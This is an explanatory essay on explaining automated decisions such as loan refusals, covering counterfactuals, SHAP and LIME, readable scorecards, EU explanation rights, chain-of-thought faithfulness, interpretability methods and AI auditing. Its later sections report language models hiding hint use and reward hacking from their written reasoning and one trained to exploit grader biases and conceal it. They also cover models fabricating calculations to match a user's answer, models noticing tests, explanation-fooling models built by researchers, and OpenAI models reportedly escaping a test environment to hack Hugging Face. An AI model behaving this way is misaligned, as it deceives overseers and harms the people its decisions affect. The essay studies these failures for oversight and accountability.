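He is partly lucky, though. If incomes typically varied by €20,000, the change in income would have a distance of only 1.5, and the bank would tell him that he should have earned €50,000, which is just as true but wouldn't lead him to the error. Wachter and colleagues therefore suggest giving people several counterfactuals. This would also help people challenge discrimination. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (Górski, 2026) gives the example of a 55-year-old who would have got credit if he had been 50 or younger. He can't act on that, but he could use it in court, so a bank that chooses which counterfactual to send has an obvious reason not to send that one.

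Counterfactuals can also fail people who follow them. Günther and colleagues imagine a 32-year-old with $4,000 in her account, whose bank tells her to raise the balance to $14,000. She saves for two years and applies again at 34, but a complicated model may treat her differently at that age. It may even reject a balance above $14,000. The researchers propose that banks send an "explanation card" stating the conditions under which the advice holds. In their example, built from German credit data, an applicant needs savings of 100 marks. The card says that higher savings would also be enough, but that opening a current account could invalidate the advice and a new job could change the result.

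Such a card would let people plan, which is one of the main reasons to think they are owed an explanation. But it would be no use if the bank replaced its model before they applied again.

### Models that people can read

SHAP values and counterfactuals are post-hoc explanations, which means that a separate method computes them afterwards and leaves the model as it is. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that organisations making serious decisions about people should use models simple enough to read instead. The bank could replace its network with a scorecard:

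| | 0 points | 2 points | 3 points | 4 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly income | Under €15,000 | €15,000 to €30,000 | | Over €30,000 |
| Debt | Over €25,000 | €15,000 to €25,000 | | Under €15,000 |
| Missed payments in two years | One or more | | None | |

Suppose the bank lends to anyone with at least 7 points. The applicant has never missed a payment, so his file gives him 2 + 0 + 3 = 5 points. If the file listed his debt correctly, he would have 9. He can work this out by hand and find every change that would reverse the decision, without relying on the bank to select one. The scorecard is additive, so the points for his debt don't depend on his income.

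Rudin's main argument is that a post-hoc explanation of a black-box model must sometimes be wrong. If it matched the model in every case, a bank could use the explanation instead of the model. If it matches in 90 per cent of cases, one applicant in ten gets a wrong explanation and cannot tell that it is wrong.

New York's parole board refused to release a prisoner, Glenn Rodríguez, after COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates the risk of reoffending, rated him a high risk. He found a wrong answer on his assessment form but couldn't show how much it had affected the rating, because the company kept the formula secret. With a published scorecard, he could have worked out how much the mistake mattered.

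The usual objection to simple models is that they are less accurate. Lundberg and Lee observe that complex models often achieve the highest accuracy on large modern data sets. In 2015 Stefan Lessmann and colleagues compared 41 methods on eight sets of credit data, and several complex ones predicted defaults better than logistic regression, the traditional basis of scorecards. A bank that uses a less accurate model makes more bad loans and refuses more people who would have repaid.

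Rudin thinks this loss is largely a myth when the data consist of meaningful facts such as income and earlier convictions. One of her examples uses three rules to predict which defendants will be arrested again: men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and anyone with more than three. On data from Florida, these rules were about as accurate as COMPAS. In 2018 her team entered a competition run by the credit-scoring company FICO to explain black-box models of home loans. They submitted a readable model instead, and found it about as accurate as the black boxes they tried. Sven Kruschel and colleagues (2025) compared seven kinds of additive model with seven common machine-learning methods on 20 data sets and found no strict trade-off between accuracy and readability.

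These results are compatible with Lessmann's, because plain logistic regression is only one readable model and a more carefully built one may do better. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) says that most people who use machine learning never try to build one. For loans, the loss of accuracy is probably small, and a lender that insists on a black box should have to show what it gains. Górski cites research in which banks already tended to choose simpler models that were accurate enough. The case for requiring a readable model is weaker when an employer's software analyses free text or video interviews, because nobody has a good way of turning these into a short list of points.

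A readable model can still be unfair. Anyone who reads Rudin's three rules can see that young men do worse under them than young women with the same record, and can object to that without first having to find out what the model does.

### Disagreement and manipulation

The bank's choice of reference customer can change the main reason given for the refusal. If that customer earns €60,000 and owes €20,000, the applicant's income gets a share of −20.5 and his debt only −8.5. His income is now the main reason, although the model and the decision are the same.

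Another popular method, LIME, gives a third answer. It slightly alters the applicant's data many times, records how the score changes, and fits a simple formula to the results. Close to this applicant, the network behaves like

score = 5 × income − 5 × debt

so LIME would give income and debt equal weight. None of these results contains an error. SHAP compares the applicant with somebody else, while LIME measures the effect of small changes to his own data. But he receives only one of them, probably without being told which question it answers.

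In 2022 Satyapriya Krishna and colleagues applied six explanation methods to models trained on real data and found that the methods often disagreed about which inputs mattered most. The data scientists they consulted had no principled way of choosing between the methods and relied on rules of thumb.

A dishonest company can go further and design a model so that its explanations look innocent. LIME and SHAP both work by having the model score invented people, such as the two mixtures of applicant and customer in the table above. With more inputs, many of these people look odd, like a 20-year-old who has worked for the same employer for 30 years. In 2020 Dylan Slack and colleagues trained a program to recognise them. One of their systems predicted reoffending from race alone for real people, but used a harmless fact for invented ones. The explanations then usually gave the harmless fact as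 the reason, though the trick worked better against LIME than against SHAP. Volkswagen had similarly designed diesel cars to reduce their emissions only during official tests.

In 2021 Domen Vreš and Marko Robnik-Šikonja made the trick harder by generating more realistic invented people. The same year, Slack and colleagues showed that counterfactuals are vulnerable as well. They trained models that seemed to require equally large changes from two groups, but after a tiny alteration to one group's data, that group could get a better decision with much smaller changes. Hyunseung Hwang and colleagues reported in 2025 that even ordinary decisions about how to record data, such as grouping ages into bands, can make a sensitive fact appear less important in SHAP's results. A company could therefore hide discrimination without building a system as elaborate as Slack's.

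A refused applicant has almost no chance of detecting this from the explanation he receives. But Slack's system still discriminated against real people, so anyone who could compare its decisions about many of them would have found the pattern.

### The GDPR and the *Dun & Bradstreet* ruling

Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) notes that many scholars doubted whether this right would be effective, partly because it covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. A bank could try to avoid it by having an employee approve each refusal. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice made this harder when it ruled, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that an agency's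 score can itself be an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it.

The court said more about the explanation itself in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found that she couldn't afford it. When she asked for an explanation, the agency gave her a score and said it had weighted certain social and demographic facts about her equally. According to this information, her credit was very good.

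An Austrian court ruled that the agency had broken the law, but the agency told her nothing more, so she asked a court in Vienna to enforce the ruling. An expert advised that she should receive her data, the formula, the value for each factor and the ranges of data that received the same value. He also wanted her to have a list of scores calculated by the same rule over a year, so she could check whether the explanation was true.

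On 27 February 2025 the Court of Justice confirmed that people have "a genuine right to an explanation" of how an automated decision about them came about. A company has to describe the procedure and principles it actually applied in a way the person can understand, even if its system is complex. Sending a complex formula or a detailed account of every step doesn't satisfy this duty. The court suggested that it could be enough to tell the person how much the result would have changed if their personal data had been different.

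That is close to a counterfactual explanation. The sentence about owing €10,000 would probably meet the standard, but the network's six weights would not. A bare list of SHAP values might also fail, because few people could understand it without help. The words "actually applied" seem to rule out explanations like those Slack's system produced, however clear they are.

Agencies often refuse to explain scores because, they say, their methods are trade secrets. The court held that a company making this claim must give the information to the data-protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. Austrian law had generally denied people access when it would reveal a trade secret, and the court ruled that EU law doesn't allow such a blanket exclusion. This is a sensible compromise, because a judge can compare the explanation with the real calculation even if the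 customer never sees the formula. But the customer has to complain first, and few people will do so over a phone contract.

The court did not adopt the expert's list. It pointed out that a different part of Article 15 gives people access to their data, so they can check whether it is correct. That right may be more useful to the loan applicant than an explanation of the model, because a copy of his file would show him the €30,000 debt. He would still need the explanation to prove that the mistake changed the result.

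### Consumer credit and the AI Act

Article 18 of the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2023/2225* (2023) now gives borrowers a more specific right to an explanation. A consumer can demand a clear one whenever the lender's assessment "involves" automated processing of personal data, so the right applies even when an employee approves the decision. He can also give his own view and ask the lender to review the decision. Member states had to apply these rules from 20 November 2026, according to Regulation Tomorrow (2023). The directive also bars lenders from using information from social networks, or sensitive data such as health or ethnic origin, to assess borrowers. An applicant who learns that such data influenced his score therefore has a strong reason to contest it.

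The directive requires the explanation to cover the "logic" of the processing and its effects on the decision, but doesn't define either. Górski thinks lenders should interpret this as a duty to justify the refusal by setting out the facts, the relevant rules of law and contract, and an argument connecting them, as a judge does. In earlier research, explanation software highlighted the most influential passages in documents, but people who saw them were unsure how to interpret the highlights.

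Górski is right that a justification is easier to understand and to argue with than a set of weights. But it may have nothing to do with what the model responded to. A bank could cite an applicant's debt to justify refusing him even if its model had penalised him for his postcode. He needs a justification to judge whether the bank had a lawful reason, but he also needs a faithful explanation to know whether that reason decided his case.

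For decisions about hiring and welfare benefits, the main new right to an explanation is in the EU's AI Act. *Article 86*, as published by the AI Act Service Desk, gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. It applies to decisions that rely on a high-risk system and significantly affect someone in a way that they think harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The decision need not be fully automated, so a rejected candidate could use the right even if a manager made the final choice after reading the software's ranking.

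Article 86 also applies only where no other EU law provides the same right. Günther and colleagues mention it as a possible basis for giving their loan applicant an explanation, but Górski argues that the directive applies instead for consumer credit.

The right has no practical effect yet. Article 86 formally began to apply on 2 August 2026, but the rules that classify systems as high-risk did not. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems used in areas such as hiring, credit and benefits. The European Commission's *AI Omnibus Q&A session* (2025) on the proposed delay explained that until those rules apply, no system counts as high-risk and nobody has to explain a decision under Article 86.

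Even then, the Act will cover systems already in use only if their design changes significantly after that date. Public authorities must make their older systems comply by 2 August 2030, so a benefits claimant will eventually have the right to an explanation. A private employer that installs hiring software in 2027 and never changes it significantly may never have to give candidates an explanation under the Act. Candidates would have to rely on the GDPR and show that the software, rather than the manager, had in effect made the decision.

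## Can the reasoning of a large language model be read truthfully?

The bank's network takes in two numbers, but a lender could give a large language model the whole application, including letters. Many such models write out their reasoning before they answer, so a refused applicant could ask to read an explanation in ordinary language. However, the way a model generates text does not guarantee that this reasoning is faithful, meaning that it matches what actually led to the answer. Researchers can check by changing the question or the reasoning and seeing whether the answer changes, or by examining the network's internal activity.

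### Planted hints

Suppose the bank's model would approve 1,000 applications. A researcher adds the note "The branch manager thinks we should refuse this" to each one and runs the model again, and it now refuses 200. Because a model's answers can vary between runs, she reruns the original applications to check that few decisions change by chance. Then she reads the reasoning behind the 200 refusals, leaving out the other 800 applications because the note didn't change their outcome. If 50 refusals mention the manager's note and 150 cite only debts and income, the reasoning is faithful about the note in 25 per cent of the cases it affected.

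In *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran this kind of test with multiple-choice questions and six kinds of hint. Some hints were harmless, such as a remark that a professor favoured one answer, while others were things a model arguably should not use, such as an answer obtained through unauthorised access to a computer system. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned it 25 per cent of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1's 39 per cent. For the unauthorised-access hint, the figures were 41 per cent for Claude and 19 per cent for R1. Reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average than reasoning that mentioned it, so lack of space does not explain the omissions.

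The Anthropic researchers also trained a model on tasks where a flaw in the scoring rewarded wrong answers. The model learned to exploit the flaw more than 99 per cent of the time, but in five of the six settings this appeared in its reasoning in fewer than 2 per cent of cases. A company that checked for cheating only by reading the reasoning would have missed nearly all of it in those settings.

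An omission may matter less than these rates suggest. A one-line hint can be simple enough for a model to follow without writing about it. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tried more complicated hints in 2025 and found that when a model had to work through a hint in writing to use it, the reasoning almost always showed that it had used the hint. Written reasoning may therefore be poor evidence of whether the manager's note influenced a refusal, but much better evidence of a fraud that takes twenty steps to plan.

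*Lie to Me* (2026) discusses the distinction between faithfulness and "monitorability", which is how well a reader can detect a problem from the reasoning. Reasoning can seem faithful but still be hard to monitor because it omits an important factor, and model families differ sharply in this. The paper also cites evidence that the reasoning a model writes before its answer may be more faithful than the answer the user sees. A bank that kept only the final answer might therefore discard the more faithful part.

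### Tests without hints

Planted hints are artificial, but *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) also found unfaithful reasoning on ordinary questions without them. One sign of unfaithfulness is that a model gives the same answer to two contradictory questions, with a different argument each time. If a model answers "yes" when asked whether one river is longer than another, and "yes" again when the rivers are swapped, at least one of its arguments is wrong, and a general preference for "yes" may explain both answers. Models trained to reason at length were more faithful than others, but not entirely faithful.

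Researchers can also alter the reasoning. In 2023 Tamera Lanham and colleagues cut it short, inserted mistakes or reworded it, and then let the model finish. If the answer depends on the reasoning, a mistake in the middle should often change the answer. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) notes that models could still reach the right answer after such changes. This shows they didn't need the written reasoning, although it might still describe a calculation that also took place inside the network. The same paper cites Letitia Parcalabescu and Anette Frank, who point out that existing tests of faithfulness measure whether a model's outputs are consistent, not how it works internally.

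Newer models may be harder to monitor because they need to write out less of their reasoning. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. He adds that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

A model can give an answer without mentioning what influenced it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number between 0 and 100. Given only this request, the model always answered with an odd number. When its hidden instructions also contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, it almost always answered with an even one, such as 42, and never mentioned the reward. The researchers had to look inside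 the network to find out what had happened between the request and the answer.

### Separating features

When a language model processes a word, each of its neurons takes a value. In a large model, many neurons seem to respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation, called superposition, is that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many neurons and uses each neuron for many concepts.

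A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to separate these concepts. Its encoder turns the model's activity into a long list of features, most of them at zero, and its decoder tries to rebuild the activity from that list. Training reduces this loss:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ)

Here x is the model's activity, x̂ is the rebuilt version, and the f's are the strengths of the features, which can't be negative. The first term measures how far x̂ is from x. The second penalizes the use of features, and λ sets the size of that penalty.

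Suppose two neurons have to represent three concepts. Music raises only the first neuron and rivers only the second, so one unit of music has the activity (1, 0) and one unit of rivers has (0, 1). Debt raises both, with the activity (0.6, 0.8). If the neurons' values are 3 and 4, two lists of features would rebuild them exactly:

| Features | Rebuilt activity | Error | Penalty if λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
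| Debt 5 | (3, 4) | 0 | 0.5 |
| Music 3, rivers 4 | (3, 4) | 0 | 0.7 |

The loss is lower for the first list, so the autoencoder identifies the text as being about debt. This is usually a sensible guess, because a short text rarely involves many concepts. But if the text described a concert beside a river, the autoencoder would be wrong even though it had rebuilt the activity perfectly. In practice, the autoencoder learns its features from a large amount of activity without being given the concepts, and people or other models then label each feature by looking at the passages that activate it most.

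Even correct features can be hard to use because there are so many of them. Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that a short conversation can produce thousands to millions of feature values, many of them about grammar or other things irrelevant to safety. They tried averaging the activity over a whole turn of conversation. In one example, a model wrongly gave 95 as the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it. The strongest ordinary features concerned arithmetic and digits, while the strongest averaged feature concerned wrong answers to number puzzles. A model used as a judge chose the averaged features as the better full description of a turn 77 per cent of the time, but they were worse at distinguishing one turn from another.

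### Tracing an answer

Features show which concepts are active but not how the model gets from one to the next. For this, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used a relative of the sparse autoencoder called a cross-layer transcoder. Its features predict what the model's neurons will pass on to later layers, so they can take the neurons' place. Its penalty levels off as a feature gets stronger, which discourages the use of many features more than the use of strong ones. The researchers then run a prompt through this replacement model and draw an attribution graph, in which each arrow from one feature to another has the strength

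arrow = activity of the first feature × weight of the connection

In an invented example, a "Texas" feature with an activity of 2 and a connection of weight 3 adds 6 (2 × 3) to the input of a feature that promotes the word "Austin". A "capital" feature with an activity of 4 and a connection of weight 1 adds another 4. The graph shows how much of the total input of 10 came from each feature.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku as it completed a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph showed features for Dallas activating features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce "Austin". A shortcut from Dallas to Austin operated alongside these steps.

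The graph describes the replacement model, so the researchers tested it by altering the features in the original model. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, the model produced words that weren't capitals. Replacing the Texas features with California features taken from a sentence about Oakland made the model answer "Sacramento". This is strong evidence that the step through Texas was real, because a wrong account of the mechanism probably wouldn't have predicted that answer.

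The same method showed that the model added numbers differently from the way it described. Lindsey and colleagues asked it to add 36 and 59. One path through the network estimated the total at about 92. A second path worked out only the last digit, which is 5 because 6 and 9 make 15. The model answered 95, the only number near 92 that ends in 5. When asked how it had done the sum, it described the schoolbook method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and adding the tens.

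The model learned to add by whatever method reduced its errors, and it learned to describe addition from explanations that people had written. Its training never required the two to match, so the model need not have been hiding anything. Reasoning that a model writes before its answer can help produce that answer, but this description came afterwards, so it can't have helped.

A model may write its reasoning before its answer and still have chosen the answer in advance. Lindsey and colleagues asked the model to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5 and round down, and told it that the user had got 4. The correct answer is 3, because the cosine is about 0.755, but the model wrote out a calculation that arrived at 4. The graph showed that it had worked backwards from the user's answer to find a cosine that would produce it. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, an account of the research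 for general readers, describes a similar mathematics example, in which Claude settles on the result first and then finds the steps. A bank's model could likewise work backwards from a manager's opinion and give the applicant a list of reasons that looked like a calculation.

### What the graphs leave out

Attribution graphs gave Lindsey and colleagues satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The examples they published were the successes, and even in those the graphs captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

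Some of the loss comes from the replacement model. The largest one Ameisen and colleagues built for a smaller test model predicted the same next token as the original in half of a set of moderately difficult cases. For each prompt they study, they therefore add corrections that make the outputs match exactly, but nobody can interpret these corrections. The method also takes the model's attention, the mechanism that moves information from one word to another, as given, so a graph doesn't explain why the model used information from one part of an application and not another.

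Researchers lose more information when they make a graph small enough to read. The full graph for even a short prompt can have millions of arrows. Ameisen and colleagues' usual pruning removes about nine features in ten and loses about 20 per cent of the behaviour explained, yet the remaining graph often has hundreds of features and tens of thousands of arrows. People then group the features by hand and name each group. A one-page diagram of why a model refused a loan would therefore depend on many human choices.

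### Translating activity into text

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' method avoids lists of features by turning the model's activity into sentences. They make two copies of the language model. The first receives the activity at one word and writes a description of it. The second sees only the description and tries to rebuild the activity. Training reduces the average squared difference between the original activity h and the rebuilt activity ĥ, and the researchers report the result as

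share explained = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

where h̄ is the average activity over many texts. Always guessing the average would score 0, and perfect rebuilding would score 1. Their translators scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

This training doesn't reward descriptions for being true or readable. The two copies could therefore develop a private code, and some early versions did degenerate into garbled text. The researchers prevented this by first training both copies on ordinary summaries. To check for hidden codes, they also paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their parts and translated them into French. The second copy could still rebuild the activity almost as well, so most of the information was in the words' ordinary meaning.

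As with graphs, the best evidence comes from altering something and checking whether the output changes as predicted. Opus 4.6 tended to complete a rhyme about a carrot with "rabbit", and the translation mentioned a rabbit before the model had started the line. The researchers replaced "rabbit" with "mouse" in the translation, changed related words, converted the edited text back into activity and added the difference to the model's activity. The rhyme changed as intended about half the time. In the experiment with odd and even numbers, the translation mentioned the reward that the model's answer had left out. Changing "reward" to "penalty" made the model much more likely to give the odd number the user had asked for, and random changes of the same kind had less effect.

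Translations can also reveal when a model treats a conversation as a test, which may change how it behaves. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for signs that Opus 4.6 was doing this in 16 sets of test conversations. In ten sets, more than 5 per cent of the conversations showed such signs, and in seven of those ten the model never wrote that it might be in a test. The rate in ordinary coding conversations was 4 per cent, and the two conversations that showed signs were both about designing tests. These rates are useful only for comparison. In one test about blackmail, the translations showed fewer signs than the model's own text did, apparently because the researchers translated only 50 words from each long response.

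The main weakness of these translations is that they can contain made-up details. A translation of the activity behind a passage on Korean history named a historical source that the passage didn't mention. The translator usually got the theme right but often got details wrong, and further training didn't reduce the errors. Claims that recur over several neighbouring words are more reliable, so the researchers look for repetition and check important findings by other methods. This suits an engineer looking for the cause of a fault much better than it suits the loan applicant, who needs the details. If a translation correctly mentioned debt but included a made-up missed payment, he could end up searching his file for an error that wasn't there.

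The method can nevertheless find things that sparse autoencoders miss. In one experiment, AI agents had to work out why a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku behaved oddly. Researchers had trained the model to exploit known biases in the system that scored its answers, and to conceal this. Agents with a translator could identify the cause without seeing any training data, but sparse autoencoders didn't reliably help.

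### Optimists and sceptics

These results help explain the change of direction at Anthropic. According to Lindsey, fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating its internal activity into text is proving tractable. Some of the monitors Anthropic runs on its deployed models are already based on such tools, but Lindsey's team doesn't consider the tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Google DeepMind's interpretability team had made a similar change a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith et al., 2025) describes the team's move away from ambitious reverse-engineering towards problems whose solutions it can test. Earlier that year the team had found that sparse autoencoders were worse than much simpler detectors at recognising harmful requests.

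Cammarata thinks the field gave up too soon on its original aim of understanding individual neurons. He argues that he and others misread the early evidence for superposition. One famous image model seemed full of neurons that each responded to unrelated things, but after ordinary improvements to its design, with the same size and training data, 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret. He attributes most of the remaining confusion to how neurons develop during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain those letter sequences. Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think it was detecting unrelated things. If he is right, researchers can study neurons directly and avoid the errors that a replacement model introduces.

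Sceptics object that people can find a plausible story in almost anything. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis of the time made so many comparisons that some appeared, by chance, to show activity related to human emotions. The paper reports similar failures in AI, where sparse autoencoders and other methods have produced convincing explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. Méloux and colleagues want researchers to treat each explanation as a statistical estimate, state its uncertainty and test it against specific alternatives.

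This objection is serious for any claim that rests on labels, including much of Cammarata's evidence that most neurons have one main job. testingthewaters mentions a more behavioural result from the same company, which found that removing the weakest 92 per cent of neuron activity in one type of model increased its loss by only 2.9 per cent. This shows that relatively little of the activity matters much at any moment, but not that anyone has labelled it correctly. The Sacramento experiment is harder to dismiss, because the researchers chose the labels before they measured the effects and the result was a specific new answer. Even such experiments need comparisons, like the test with random changes in the experiment on odd and even numbers, because Méloux and colleagues found that causal methods can mislead too.

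### Who can look inside

Testing a model with planted hints requires only the ability to submit inputs and read the outputs, so a journalist or consumer group could submit invented applications with and without a manager's note and compare the results. If the company shows only a summary of the model's reasoning, or none of it, the testers can still find out whether the note changes the decision, but not whether the original reasoning mentioned it.

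All the internal methods require access to a model's weights, or at least to the activity they produce. For models with published weights, outsiders already have good tools. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues released their training code and translators for several popular open models. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved way to read out the concepts active in a model's intermediate layers, and have published the code and a demonstration on an open model that anyone can try. The translators need a lot of computing. Training one for a model with 27 billion weights took a day and a half on 16 powerful chips, and the translator must generate about 500 tokens of description for each word it examines. A lender that runs an open model on its own computers could pay for this in a disputed case, but hardly for every refusal.

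A lender that rents a closed model over the internet can't look inside it, and neither can the applicant's lawyer. Most of what the public knows about Claude's internal activity comes from Anthropic, which also sells Claude. Its researchers have been open about their methods' failures, but outsiders still can't repeat the work. For example, the experiment with odd and even numbers depends on small technical settings, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that it doesn't seem to work through the public version of the service, so a customer probably couldn't check even the model's visible behaviour.

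## What can auditors establish that published information cannot?

An investor who can't follow a company's accounts can still rely on them if an accountant has compared them with the invoices and bank statements and signed a report. An audit can do the same for people who can't test an AI system themselves. They don't need to understand the model, but they still have to decide whether to believe the auditor.

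Suppose the bank's website says that its model has been "independently audited for fairness". The refused applicant can't judge this claim without knowing who did the audit and who paid for it. He also needs to know what access the auditor had, because a firm that read only the bank's summary can't vouch for anything else. He needs to know which standard of fairness the auditor used, since a model that refuses men and women equally often may still refuse people because of errors in their files. If the bank removed anything from the report, the auditor should be free to say so and explain whether the removal affected the conclusion. The bank could publish all of this without revealing its model or any customer's data.

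### What each kind of access reveals

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes four kinds of access. The last column of the table applies them to the bank.

| Access | What the auditor gets | What an auditor of the bank could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Outputs for any inputs the auditor submits | Whether changing only the postcode changes the decision |
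| Grey-box | Some internal numbers, such as probabilities | How close the model came to the opposite decision |
| White-box | The weights and internal activity, and the ability to train the model further | Which parts of the network respond to the postcode |
| Outside-the-box | Training data, code, documents and the developer's own test results | Whether the bank knew about the problem, and where it came from |

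An informative audit needs at least black-box access, according to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024). With this access, auditors can query a system to see what it does rather than rely on documents that describe what its developer intended. The same method works on a scorecard and on a network with billions of weights, and auditors can repeat a query as often as necessary.

But nobody can query a system with every possible input, so the results depend on which inputs the auditor thinks of. Casper and colleagues add that a system can pass simple statistical tests for discrimination while its internal reasoning is still biased, and that a developer who knows the test cases can fix the outputs for those cases alone. Queries also don't show whether a chatbot's refusal of a dangerous request came from the model or from a filter. The difference matters because someone who stole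 the model's weights would not get the filter.

With white-box access, auditors can calculate which small changes to an input push the model towards a failure, which is much faster than guessing. They can trace the model's internal activity with interpretability tools. They can also train the model a little further to see whether a harmful ability that the developer had only suppressed comes back.

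White-box access wouldn't help the illustrator much. In Casper and colleagues' list of auditing techniques, examining the training data and judging the developer's methods both require outside-the-box access. An auditor with a copy of the data and no access to the model could answer her question better than one who had only the model's weights.

Developers object that weights and records could leak if auditors had access to them. Casper and colleagues reply that auditors can run any analysis on the developer's computers without being able to copy the weights, or work in a secure room under a confidentiality agreement. In 2021 Google told EU legislators that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to source code. That is probably true of code alone, which reveals little about a trained network, but it isn't a good reason to limit auditors to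 queries.

### Three thousand tests without a failure

Suppose an auditor picks 3,000 of the bank's applications at random, works out the correct decision for each, and finds that the model got every one right. If the model's true failure rate were p, the chance of this result would be

(1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰

This falls to 5 per cent when

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/3000) ≈ 0.001

Any failure rate above about 0.1 per cent would therefore have had less than a 5 per cent chance of producing no failures. Statisticians would say with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below about 0.1 per cent. This limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of tests, so lowering it to 0.01 per cent would take 30,000 tests without a failure. A limit of 0.1 per cent would still allow up to 1,000 wrong decisions a year at a bank with a million applications.

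The calculation holds only if the tests resemble real use. Suppose one applicant in ten is self-employed, but the auditor's 3,000 cases all come from people with salaries. The model could have a failure rate of 10 per cent, by being wrong about every self-employed applicant, and still pass every test. If the sample includes 300 self-employed people and the model passes all of those cases, the results support an upper limit of only about 1 per cent on the failure rate for that group. The inference is weaker still if the model can distinguish tests from real use, because it may behave differently in each.

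A published result has another weakness that an auditor can remove. A model with a failure rate of 0.1 per cent has about a 5 per cent chance of passing 3,000 tests without a failure. If the developer runs 20 such sets of tests, the chance that at least one comes out clean is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

The developer could publish that set and leave out the others. Readers would see 3,000 successes and no failures, as they would for a much better model. An auditor who runs the tests, or who can see the record of every test the developer ran, won't mistake this model for the better one.

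### Grades of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that public information can't give people well-calibrated trust in the companies that build the most capable models, because many of the important details are legitimately confidential and take an expert to interpret. It proposes four levels of assurance for audits of these companies, similar to those accountants use in finance to state how much assurance their work provides.

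| Level | Length | Main access | Readiness in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of a model, and a little internal information | Achievable |
| 2, moderate | Months at least | Some model internals, safety documents, samples of logs, interviews with staff | Expected by mid-2026 |
| 3, high | Several years | The weights of every model, and authority to examine any area of concern | Not yet feasible |
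| 4, very high | Continuous | Full understanding of the company's systems, hardware and governance | Not yet feasible |

The first two levels can catch honest mistakes but probably not deliberate fraud. An auditor has to reach the fourth level to rule out serious deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level as a minimum for all these developers and the second as an early goal for the leading ones. Many of the paper's contributors work for organisations that evaluate AI, so they might gain from more auditing.

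One argument for having auditors examine the whole company is that a correct finding about one model can give a false picture of the rest. A developer may have internal models with more freedom and fewer safeguards than its public ones. In July 2026, two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as Stan (2026) recounts in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. An audit limited to the product that customers use would not have covered that environment.

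Findings also go out of date, sometimes within days. The bank might lower its threshold or add a new data source the week after an audit. Brundage and colleagues therefore want each report to state the conditions under which it holds and to expire when those conditions change. At the second level, they also want auditors to check that the model they examined is the one the company has released.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

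The evaluator METR came closer to this kind of access than most outsiders have. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, it investigated whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the work at about two and a half full-time staff and 15 interviews. METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models for free. METR's summary, quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), lists internal data on training, computing power and the test scores of unreleased models. The length of the work and the interviews resemble Brundage and colleagues' second level, but METR studied a single question. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that METR also didn't have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

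METR concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main evidence was an index combining the results of many tests, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. Mowshowitz points out that someone with only the released models' scores could argue that progress had jumped once and otherwise continued at its old rate. The internal models' scores made that argument untenable.

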